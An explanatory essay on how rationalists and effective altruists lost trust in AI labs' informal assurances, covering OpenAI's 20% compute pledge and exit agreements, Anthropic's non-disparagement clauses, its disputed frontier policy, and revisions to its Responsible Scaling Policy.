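# How rationalists and effective altruists came to distrust AI labs' informal assurances

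## Why did rationalists and effective altruists trust AI labs, and what first broke that trust?

The rationalists are a community that grew up around the internet forum LessWrong. They share an interest in clear reasoning, and many have long feared that advanced AI could kill everyone. Effective altruists (EAs) use evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good, and preventing an AI catastrophe became one of their movement's main causes. The two groups overlap heavily, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Until about 2023, many members of both communities funded AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models), worked at them and defended them, partly because they trusted what the labs' leaders and staff told them. Many have since stopped relying on the labs' assurances.

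Rationalists and effective altruists trusted the labs' word for personal reasons. Lab staff were often their friends or former colleagues, and lab leaders talked about the danger of AI the way they did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2015 blog post that a superhuman machine would not need to be evil to wipe people out, since it might just not care about them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Early recruits took significant pay cuts to work for Altman.

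Another reason for trust was the theory that if someone was going to build dangerous AI anyway, it was better for careful people to do it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described Anthropic's version in the comments on Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). In that version, a lab with state-of-the-art models can do safety research on them, and it gets "a seat at the table" with the other labs and some influence over what they do. Habryka thought the goal wasn't crazy. But the theory only works if the people running the lab really are more careful than their competitors, and outsiders mostly had to take those people's word for it.

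### What a statement can bind

A lab's statement about its future conduct can be an intention, a policy, or a binding commitment. A leader who says "we don't plan to do that" is stating an intention, which they may honestly change. A policy is a rule that a company publishes but keeps the right to revise, and outsiders can rely on it until the company gives notice of a change. A binding commitment is a promise that holds even when keeping it becomes inconvenient, so the company owes something to anyone who relied on it.

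A commitment can bind a company legally, because a court will enforce it, or by reputation, because the company would lose recruits, allies or customers by breaking it. It can also bind morally, because breaking it would be wrong even if nobody could sue or ever found out. Outsiders without a contract have to rely on reputation, which works only if they learn what the company did and agree on what it promised. They tend not to agree on what was promised when the assurance was given in conversation, with no agreed text.

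People who make an unwritten agreement can later disagree about what it was. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman had an understanding with two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, that he would become chief executive and would resign if the other two thought it necessary. All three confirmed to the reporters that the pact existed. Altman disputed that it was a trade for the job, and Brockman called it informal, an offer Altman had made unilaterally. There was no written text to show whether Altman had made a commitment or stated an intention.

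A similar dispute helped to create Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during a deal with Microsoft. The top item was a clause in OpenAI's charter about ceasing to compete with another project that was close to building human-level AI, and assisting it instead. By Amodei's account, Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a provision in the deal that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it was there, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it existed. This account rests largely on one side's memory and notes, and Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute. Amodei left in 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Much of the safety community, meaning the people inside and outside the labs who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, shifted its hopes to the new company. Prominent figures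 urged engineers to apply, and wealthy allies invested.

### The Lightcone closure

Habryka had doubts about this early. His team, Lightcone, had run an office in Berkeley since August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes, and about 500 to 600 people had used it. In January 2023 he and his colleague Ben Pace told users that the office would close in March. They later published the internal messages explaining why.

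The decision came two months after the failure, amid allegations of fraud, of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka summed up Anthropic's plan as "we are the good guys". Anthropic would do a lot of work on making AI more capable, be involved in the decisions when it got dangerous, and then behave more reasonably than everyone else. He didn't think the plan was doomed, "but man does it rely on trusting Anthropic's leadership", and he thought he could judge the character of those leaders only slightly better than that of FTX's. Without that trust, he wrote, supporting Anthropic just meant adding another competitor to an arms race.

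Habryka accused nobody at Anthropic of lying, and he hedged a good deal. He and Pace also had reasons for closing that were unrelated to labs, such as the cost of running two sites. So the messages are poor evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but much better evidence of what the support was based on, because Habryka had spent most of a decade building the community's infrastructure and still felt he was guessing at people's character. He also said that several influential people, without first arguing the point in public, had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts on various subjects, including one that OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) very seriously.

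### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI soon gave the doubters a specific commitment to rely on, rather than just people's character. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and research teams inside a lab compete for it. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's tweet that 20% "is not a small amount".

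The announcement reassured some people. Thane Ruthenis, whose reaction Mowshowitz included in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), recalled a brief moment of tentative optimism in 2023 that OpenAI was taking alignment seriously. Leike later told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool" inside the company.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and pressed him on a call to admit a pattern of deception. The staff rebelled, Altman was back within days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Sutskever never returned to work. According to sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…* (Kahn, 2024), his absence left the Superalignment team without the only member who had enough standing to win it compute.

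Sutskever formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. In a public thread, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He didn't mention the 20%, and the claim that OpenAI broke that pledge comes from other people, nearly all of them anonymous. About half a dozen told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised share and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more chips. Most of them said the problem got worse after the board crisis, though one said it existed from the start. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained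 to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

The two groups of sources may overlap, and the people who talked to Kahn said they feared for their jobs or their equity. Still, the sources agree with each other and with Leike's signed statement, and OpenAI has published no figures contradicting them. It seems almost certain that the team got far too little compute. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because of the pledge's wording.

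One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, or 5% a year for four years, or a percent or two for three years and most of it in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also limited the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it didn't grow as the company bought more. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what labs promise, said at the time that he didn't understand why people thought it was a big commitment.

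A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total capacity then doubled annually. On a generous reading, OpenAI sets aside a fifth of those original computers for all four years, which gives safety researchers 20 units a year. On a less generous reading, it gives them 20 units in total, or 5 a year.

| Year | Total capacity | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
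|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the whole period, the generous reading comes to about 5% of OpenAI's compute and the stingy one to about 1.3%. Anyone who heard "a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety" would be badly wrong on either reading. The team reportedly got one or two per cent, which is less than either reading implies for the first year, the only year the team existed. But that amount is consistent with a reading in which most of the compute comes at the end, and on that reading nobody can show a breach before July 2027.

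Readers took OpenAI's commitment to mean a fifth of all its compute. In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other US senators (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, omitting the qualifier that this meant compute the company had already secured. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was upholding a commitment of at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured", over several years, and that this had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. He did not point out the senators' mistake. NDTV, in *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), reported his answer as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

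Kwon was half right about the team, since OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, and in the same announcement it described its work on the safety of current products like ChatGPT as separate. "Safety efforts across the company" is a much wider category, which a company selling a chatbot would spend on anyway.

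### The exit agreements

Leike's thread raised the question of why so few former employees had spoken up if things were this bad. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff, provided an answer the same week. Mowshowitz reproduced her explanation of how the papers worked.

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which work roughly like shares. For many employees the units were worth more than their salary. They could sell them only at occasional events that the company hosted, called tender offers.
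2. On joining, employees accepted terms that required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. Otherwise OpenAI would cancel their units, even the vested ones, meaning those they had already earned. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, and nobody Piper spoke to had thought much about the line.
3. On leaving, they found that the release was a long contract with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. It lasted for life and covered criticism based on public information. Someone who told a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor could have been in breach.
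4. They also had to keep the agreement secret, so they couldn't even explain why they were silent.
5. Signing didn't free them entirely, since OpenAI could still shut them out of the tender offers, and units that the holder can't sell are not worth much.

The practice went back to at least 2017, according to the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and signers took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation.

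The exit terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign them. He quit by April 2024 and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Other former employees then took the risk of showing Piper the documents. She published on 17 May, and her summary of the terms spread quickly; the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted it that day. Altman replied a day later that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. He said any former employee who was worried could contact him.

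OpenAI's claim that it had never carried out the threat was a weak defence. Someone close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who hadn't signed, so OpenAI had never had occasion to carry it out. Outsiders had only Altman's word on whether he had known about the threat, and many no longer trusted his word.

Mowshowitz argued that private relief on request wasn't enough. He wanted OpenAI to retroactively replace the release with a standard one, give Kokotajlo his equity back, free all current and former employees from non-disparagement without conditions, and let people acknowledge their confidentiality agreements. He also wanted a written promise that all current and former employees could sell at every future tender offer. OpenAI did a good part of this over the next two months. It told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever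 they had or hadn't signed, changed its paperwork, and dropped the non-disparagement terms except where the promise had been mutual. It stayed vague about tender offers. When the senators asked about them directly, Kwon repeated in his letter the assurance about cancelling equity, which is a separate issue from whether people could sell it.

The agreements damaged the two communities' trust in a way the compute pledge hadn't, because people who rely on informal assurances check them by listening to what friends say after they leave. Mowshowitz concluded that the lack of complaints from former staff could no longer count as evidence that all was well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, was also shaken, because in 2019 and 2020 he had worked with OpenAI researchers on a report about how labs could demonstrate responsible behaviour instead of just professing it. One of its recommendations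 was that employees should be able to raise concerns safely. By September 2024 this demand had been extended to AI companies in general, and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team who had answered "no comment" when people asked why he quit, put it to a Senate committee. Under the principles in his testimony (Saunders, 2024), AI companies would give up any agreement that bars criticism over risk, and any retaliation through "vested economic benefit".

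### Anthropic's concealed agreements

Many people who had given up on OpenAI by then still trusted Anthropic. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he was confident, based on information he couldn't share, that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said it had offered at least one of them significant money to do so. He knew of no case of Anthropic threatening employees' vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

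Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the thread, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. He also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them.

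Habryka said that this last part looked to him like "a straightforward lie". He wrote that the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear that signers could not mention them. McCandlish answered that Anthropic was claiming only that everyone was now free to talk, not that it had never offered a confidential agreement.

Habryka was right on the narrow question. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, asked the company to release him and then published the clauses. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* (2024) quotes a promise to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, which is too explicit to have been misunderstood. It is less clear whether McCandlish was lying. One former employee who had signed a concealed agreement wrote in the thread that it wouldn't be very surprising if McCandlish hadn't known about it. In that case McCandlish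 would not have been dishonest, but Anthropic would have issued an official assurance about its own contracts without checking them.

The other details Nanda published make Anthropic's agreement look much milder than OpenAI's. The non-disparagement clause bound both sides, with exceptions for whistleblowing protected by British law and for reports to police and regulators. Nanda had no equity to lose and got a cash payment for signing. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thought was more than it needed to do. OpenAI had threatened to take away what people had already earned, often millions of dollars, and nearly everyone who left seems to have signed. It is unknown how many people signed at Anthropic. Habryka declined to guess, and at least one employee who left in June 2023 was never offered an agreement. A commenter who had founded a startup said both clauses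 were in the severance templates he got from a leading investor and a leading law firm. That makes malice less likely, though Anthropic had asked people to trust it on the grounds that it was not an ordinary startup.

Nanda had little desire to disparage Anthropic once he was free to do so. He was broadly a fan and had recommended jobs there to friends. His main criticism was that the company had become more willing to push the frontier of AI capabilities and had never publicly stated a clear position on doing so.

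## Did Anthropic's leaders promise not to push the frontier?

Pushing the frontier means releasing a model more capable than any other publicly available. For about two years, many rationalists and EAs believed that Anthropic had promised not to do this. Nobody has found such a promise in anything the company published. But several people who talked to Dario Amodei or his staff in 2022 understood that Anthropic had a policy against pushing the frontier, and some employees have reportedly admitted that this was roughly the plan at the time. Most likely, Anthropic intended not to push the frontier, many listeners took this for a commitment, and the company dropped the plan without telling them.

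### What Anthropic said in public

The line critics quote most comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023): "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In context, it explains why the company generally doesn't publish research that makes models better. It doesn't cover which models Anthropic would release.

Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of deploying it, and begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. A reader could fairly infer that Anthropic tended to delay releases. But "smaller" suggests that Claude was still somewhat ahead when it came out, as a commenter on LessWrong noticed. Anthropic also wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about safety standards in the near future,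 so it probably didn't think it had made any yet.

Dario Amodei's interviews were just as vague. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said he thought "we shouldn't be racing ahead", building models far bigger than other organisations', or stirring up hype. He also said Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

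In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Amodei how Anthropic could keep up once training runs cost $10 billion. Amodei said it could stop working with the most advanced models if they cost too much, though he doubted that research on weaker ones would teach enough, or it could "just find a way" and accept the trade-offs. He also thought labs or governments might decide to scale more slowly, which he would support. Critics later cited this interview and the earlier one as hints that Anthropic would stay slightly behind its competitors. The earlier interview does sound like that, but in this one Amodei sounds more like he is explaining why Anthropic has to be at the frontier.

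### What people remember being told

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, gave the most consequential account. In a comment that others quoted before he deleted it, he said Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". It isn't clear when he and Amodei spoke.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI scaling, then described a talk he himself had with Amodei in late October 2022. His comment in the thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024) is the most detailed version of the supposed policy. By his account, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. It would give the public only "second-best models", and wait for someone else to release a better one before catching up, so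 that it could stay relevant without contributing to a race. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude had fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

Ruben Bloom, a longtime member of the LessWrong team, says that Anthropic employees who were justifying their part in the AI race told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company "commits to not push the frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and adds that he had the same impression. Bloom's is the only one of these accounts that attributes the word "commits" to Anthropic's side, but he wrote it years later and did not name the employees.

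All these people were looking back after they had become suspicious, which can make a memory seem clearer than it is. But one comment dates from March 2023, a year before anyone had a reason to accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In the discussion of Anthropic's post, someone reported that an employee had recently told them Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research would be relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack", to avoid speeding up the race. The report is anonymous and second-hand, but it closely matches what Gwern remembered.

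The weakest testimony comes from Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, who reported in November 2025 that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the bankrupt exchange FTX, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin doesn't quote Singh or give a date. He also says that Anthropic's leaders made this promise to many prospective employees and philanthropic investors, most of whom he doesn't name.

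Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a contrary account in the Claude 3 thread. He wrote that when he tried to work out the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. The strategy he heard was "more amorphous than that" and involved thinking carefully about when to release things and advancing capabilities in order to do safety research.

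Investors seem to have heard a third version. In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic said that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some commenters thought that this contradicted what Moskovitz had heard. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company can be far ahead of newcomers without selling the best model to the public. Anthropic could settle into a stable second place behind OpenAI, with both so far ahead that nobody else would bother to compete. That is logically possible, but it would be odd for Anthropic to leave such a plan out when asking investors for a billion dollars.

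Even Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, concedes that the evidence for this promise is largely private and therefore ambiguous to outsiders. The accounts suggest that in 2022 Amodei and some of his staff were telling people that Anthropic intended to avoid leading the race in public. They probably meant it, since the company held Claude back for months while OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is much less certain that anyone called this intention binding.

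### The release of Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. The company said the largest of the three models, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. This upset people who thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier.

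Opus was not as far ahead as the announcement suggested. On most tests, Anthropic had compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. When a commenter in the Claude 3 thread compared the scores, the November 2023 version of Turbo did better on every test with results for both models. Someone else tried both on 267 New York Times word puzzles, and Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus probably did lead on a test of graduate-level science questions. One person who had said that Opus didn't substantially advance the frontier still thought so after using it for a day, but thought it did advance the frontier at least a little, because it was better than GPT-4 at coding and mathematical reasoning in ways the tests missed.

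Either Opus wasn't ahead and the announcement was misleading, or it was ahead and Anthropic had done what many people believed it had said it wouldn't do. Anthropic's defenders could answer that matching a competitor's year-old model hardly breaks a promise to avoid *meaningful* advances, and they were probably right about that one release.

Other defenders thought the release was a good idea regardless of any promises. *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024) argued that OpenAI could charge what it liked if it alone had the best product, whereas several comparable products would split investment and leave each company with less profit. Logan Riggs's *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* (2024) weighed the possibility that a narrower lead would make OpenAI spend less on alignment against the view that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had pushed OpenAI towards better safety commitments.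 These arguments might justify changing the policy, but they don't show that Anthropic told the people who relied on the old policy about the change.

The argument about test scores soon stopped mattering. In April 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 and the coding tool Claude Code were "very clearly the frontier", and Anthropic's public models were still among the strongest in the world that December. Anthropic no longer follows any policy it may have had of releasing only second-best models.

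### Six ways to read the evidence

A LessWrong commenter who had raised Moskovitz's account with several Anthropic employees at a social event set out the possible explanations.

1. Moskovitz and Gwern heard more of a commitment than Amodei meant, and a reasonable bystander would mostly blame them.
2. Amodei expressed himself badly, in a way that was perhaps understandable but was bound to confuse people.
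3. Amodei meant it and later changed his mind. That would make it more like a broken commitment, and make later denials more like lies.
4. He deliberately kept his words vague, so as to reassure an important backer without committing to anything.
5. He lied to both of them.
6. He was lying to himself, or confused about his own intentions.

No good evidence supports the fifth reading, and the fourth and sixth depend on what Amodei was thinking. The third fits the dates best. One participant in the Claude 3 thread guessed that Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, then changed course in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had intensified the race. Gwern's conversation took place a month before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei's interview about finding a way to stay at the frontier was the following year. The second reading could also be true, because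 people who are enthusiastic about a current plan often forget to mention that it might change.

The commenter argued that outsiders don't need to settle which reading is right. Even the second is bad when the speaker is raising huge sums to build something that may be very dangerous, and on every reading except the first, people should give less weight to Amodei's other reassurances. They can work out how to interpret his statements without deciding how good a person he is. Employees had told the commenter that they found Amodei's answers to hard questions in internal meetings compelling. But if he can leave clever people reassured and mistaken, feeling reassured by him isn't much evidence.

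A simple calculation supports this. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a lab will hold back, and that its leader's listeners always come away reassured when it will. If they also come away reassured 10% of the time when it won't, feeling reassured should raise your estimate to about 91%. If they come away reassured 50% of the time when it won't, your estimate should rise only to 67%. The results are the same whether the false reassurance comes from lying or from vagueness.

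The commenter was right that innocent miscommunication should lower people's trust in later reassurance, but wrong that it hardly matters which explanation is true. The explanation affects what else people should doubt. If Amodei lied, his statements about present facts are suspect too, including the written ones. If he changed his mind, his descriptions of current plans may be accurate, but people should stop treating them as forecasts for several years ahead. If he was vague, a listener can fix most of the problem by asking "is that a commitment, and would you tell me if it changed?" and getting the answer in writing.

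### Did listeners mistake an intention for a vow?

Hubinger wasn't particularly concerned, and thought the whole thing was "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". This could explain how a loose remark turned into a promise as people repeated it around the Bay Area, but it can't explain the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who both heard it from Amodei directly.

Some of the employees at the social event gave a better answer. They said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though Anthropic might have been generally trying to do it a couple of years earlier, as part of its "de facto strategic priorities at the time". If that's true, Anthropic didn't break a promise, but the policy Moskovitz and Gwern believed in did exist, and they were mistaken only about how long it would last.

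Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, described this kind of mistake in general terms in March 2024. He thought it was often hard to tell whether someone was expressing a current intention, a commitment that extreme events might override, or a solemn vow. He suggested that when people outside the rationalist community talk about the future, rationalists should imagine the speaker first admitting that they don't really believe in plans and are making everything up as they go along. A commenter replied that Anthropic's supporters would then have had to argue that the company "sort of" felt at the moment that it would be good not to push the frontier. The commenter thought people would have behaved differently if that had been the only argument.

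The commenter's point supports the critics. If engineers took jobs and donors held back criticism because they had heard the stronger version, somebody should have told them that the weaker one was true.

Ngo also complained that people were attacking Anthropic over one offhand line in a blog post, and had even written songs about it. This was fair as far as the line itself went, but two commenters replied that it had never been the main source of the belief. People had heard it from many employees over several years, and had looked for quotations only after Claude 3 came out. One commenter found it strange that so many people would pick up the same misunderstanding, from so many sources, "in a way that's beneficial to Anthropic". The other said the most representative evidence was what employees had told them, which they didn't want to attribute to named people. A defender of Anthropic said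 this had shifted their view, but that an impression is still weaker than a commitment, and that wishful thinking could explain it, including among safety-minded Anthropic employees.

The critics' strongest point is that Anthropic didn't correct the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier, because this doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a private conversation. Wishful thinking probably contributed to the impression, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left it uncorrected. The company had an obvious interest in the belief, since safety-minded engineers would rather work somewhere that isn't racing. In March 2024 people publicly asked Anthropic whether it intended to push the frontier. It could have briefly said that it had never meant to make a binding promise, or that it had changed its mind and why. When it released its next model that June, observers were still complaining that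 it hadn't clarified. Mowshowitz wrote two years later that Anthropic must have known people were making major life decisions based on this belief, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting the record.

### Samin's post

Samin included his report about Singh in a long November 2025 post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He put the frontier assurance first in a list that also covered the non-disparagement agreements, the company's governance, its lobbying and changes to its safety policy. He addressed the post mainly to people who worked at Anthropic or were considering joining, and asked them to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

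Ngo agreed that the post contained a good deal of evidence of "shady things" and that it was useful to have it in one place. But he called "untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim", because Samin didn't say whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI labs, companies in general or some other standard. Ngo also thought Samin hadn't asked how far the gaps between Anthropic's words and actions came from deceit and how far from leaders changing their minds, which they sometimes have to do. He advised people to treat the post as a compilation of links and ignore most of the narrative. Samin replied that a true conclusion doesn't always need to be nuanced, and asked which parts were unfair. Ngo answered that the problem was the whole post, which made it hard to tell what Samin knew from what he had inferred.

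Ngo disclosed in the same discussion that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. His defence of Anthropic isn't obviously self-serving, since an investor in its main rival would, if anything, gain if Anthropic lost people's trust. However, he does have an interest in people not holding AI labs in general to loose statements.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said he had a lot of non-public information that supported very different conclusions from Samin's citations, and that several of those citations came from people he knew to have lied about the company. He has also written down red lines that would make him quit. One reader complained that outsiders can't check any of this. Another commenter thought it was probably good for the world that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but still believed that its leaders had been either dishonest about whether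 they would or negligently bad at predicting their own actions.

Another commenter supplied the standard that Ngo had found missing, saying that people trust someone who won't break a promise without explaining to those who received it why it no longer binds. Amodei had set himself a similar standard in the Future of Life Institute interview. While explaining Anthropic's legal structure, he said the important thing was to give investors, employees and the outside world the right expectations and then meet them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". Anthropic fell short of both standards on pushing the frontier, even if nobody there ever promised not to do it.

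## Did Anthropic's written safety policy bind it?

When Oliver Habryka complained to Anthropic employees that the company had broken its word about not pushing the frontier, many of them disputed it. They told him that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), unlike any such vague promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023 and removed its central promise in February 2026. In between, the policy led Anthropic to build safeguards it probably wouldn't have built otherwise. But it never made the company pause, and Anthropic dropped the hardest requirements before it had to meet them.

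### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards a model needed according to how dangerous its capabilities were. A model that could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop. In bold type on the policy's second page, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale up got ahead of its ability to follow the safety procedures. Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *A Matter of Trust*, his April 2026 post on the policy.

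A pause rule is useless if the company doesn't notice that a model has crossed the danger threshold, so Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave a margin. Anthropic measured growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient make nine times the effective compute. Anthropic was to test after every fourfold increase, and the tests were meant to detect any model within a factor of six of the threshold. A model that passed could then grow fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

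Anthropic could also loosen its commitments in two ways. It kept the right to revise the policy, and in the second version it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Its reasoning was that doing so would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

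The competitor clause was narrow, but Anthropic could use its right to revise the policy to change everything else in it. Still, a reader of the first version had reason to think Anthropic wouldn't use that right to follow its rivals. Anthropic wrote in that version that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

### How one promise disappeared

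In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level before it trained models at the level below. For example, it would have to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. This mattered because a company that waits to set a limit until its models have reached it has a strong incentive to set the limit higher.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.0, in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers every version, lists eleven changes for version 2.0 but doesn't mention this one. The same day, on its public page about the policy, Anthropic did admit that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and hadn't designed the tests in one area to give the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also loosened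 the relevant rules, extending the three-month interval to six months and making the margin an aspiration.

Anthropic acknowledged the dropped promise in the changelog for version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, and said it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it five months late. The company mentioned only the new promise on the public page. That May, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic was quietly backing away from its commitments. He then corrected his article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the page, did discuss the change.

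Anthropic announced its next change properly, but only eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The change also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees.

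Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has said that staff disagreed about what the old standard meant. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard required less, and he thinks the company probably met that version even without its most ambitious new security measure. The amendment may have resolved a real ambiguity, but it did so by adopting a standard Anthropic could meet.

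### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic no longer promises to hold back whenever its own safeguards aren't ready. It reasons that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it didn't need or invoke the competitor clause and instead used its general power to revise the policy.

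The new policy has four main parts:

- **Industry-wide recommendations.** Anthropic sets out what every developer should have to show before building models with particular dangerous abilities. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a list of dated goals for Anthropic's own safety work, which it will grade in public. It calls them "not hard commitments".
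- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes its assessment of the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If the case depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trustees who elect most of the board) must approve it.
- **External review.** Outsiders must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews before then.

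Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it's safe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither situation includes a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

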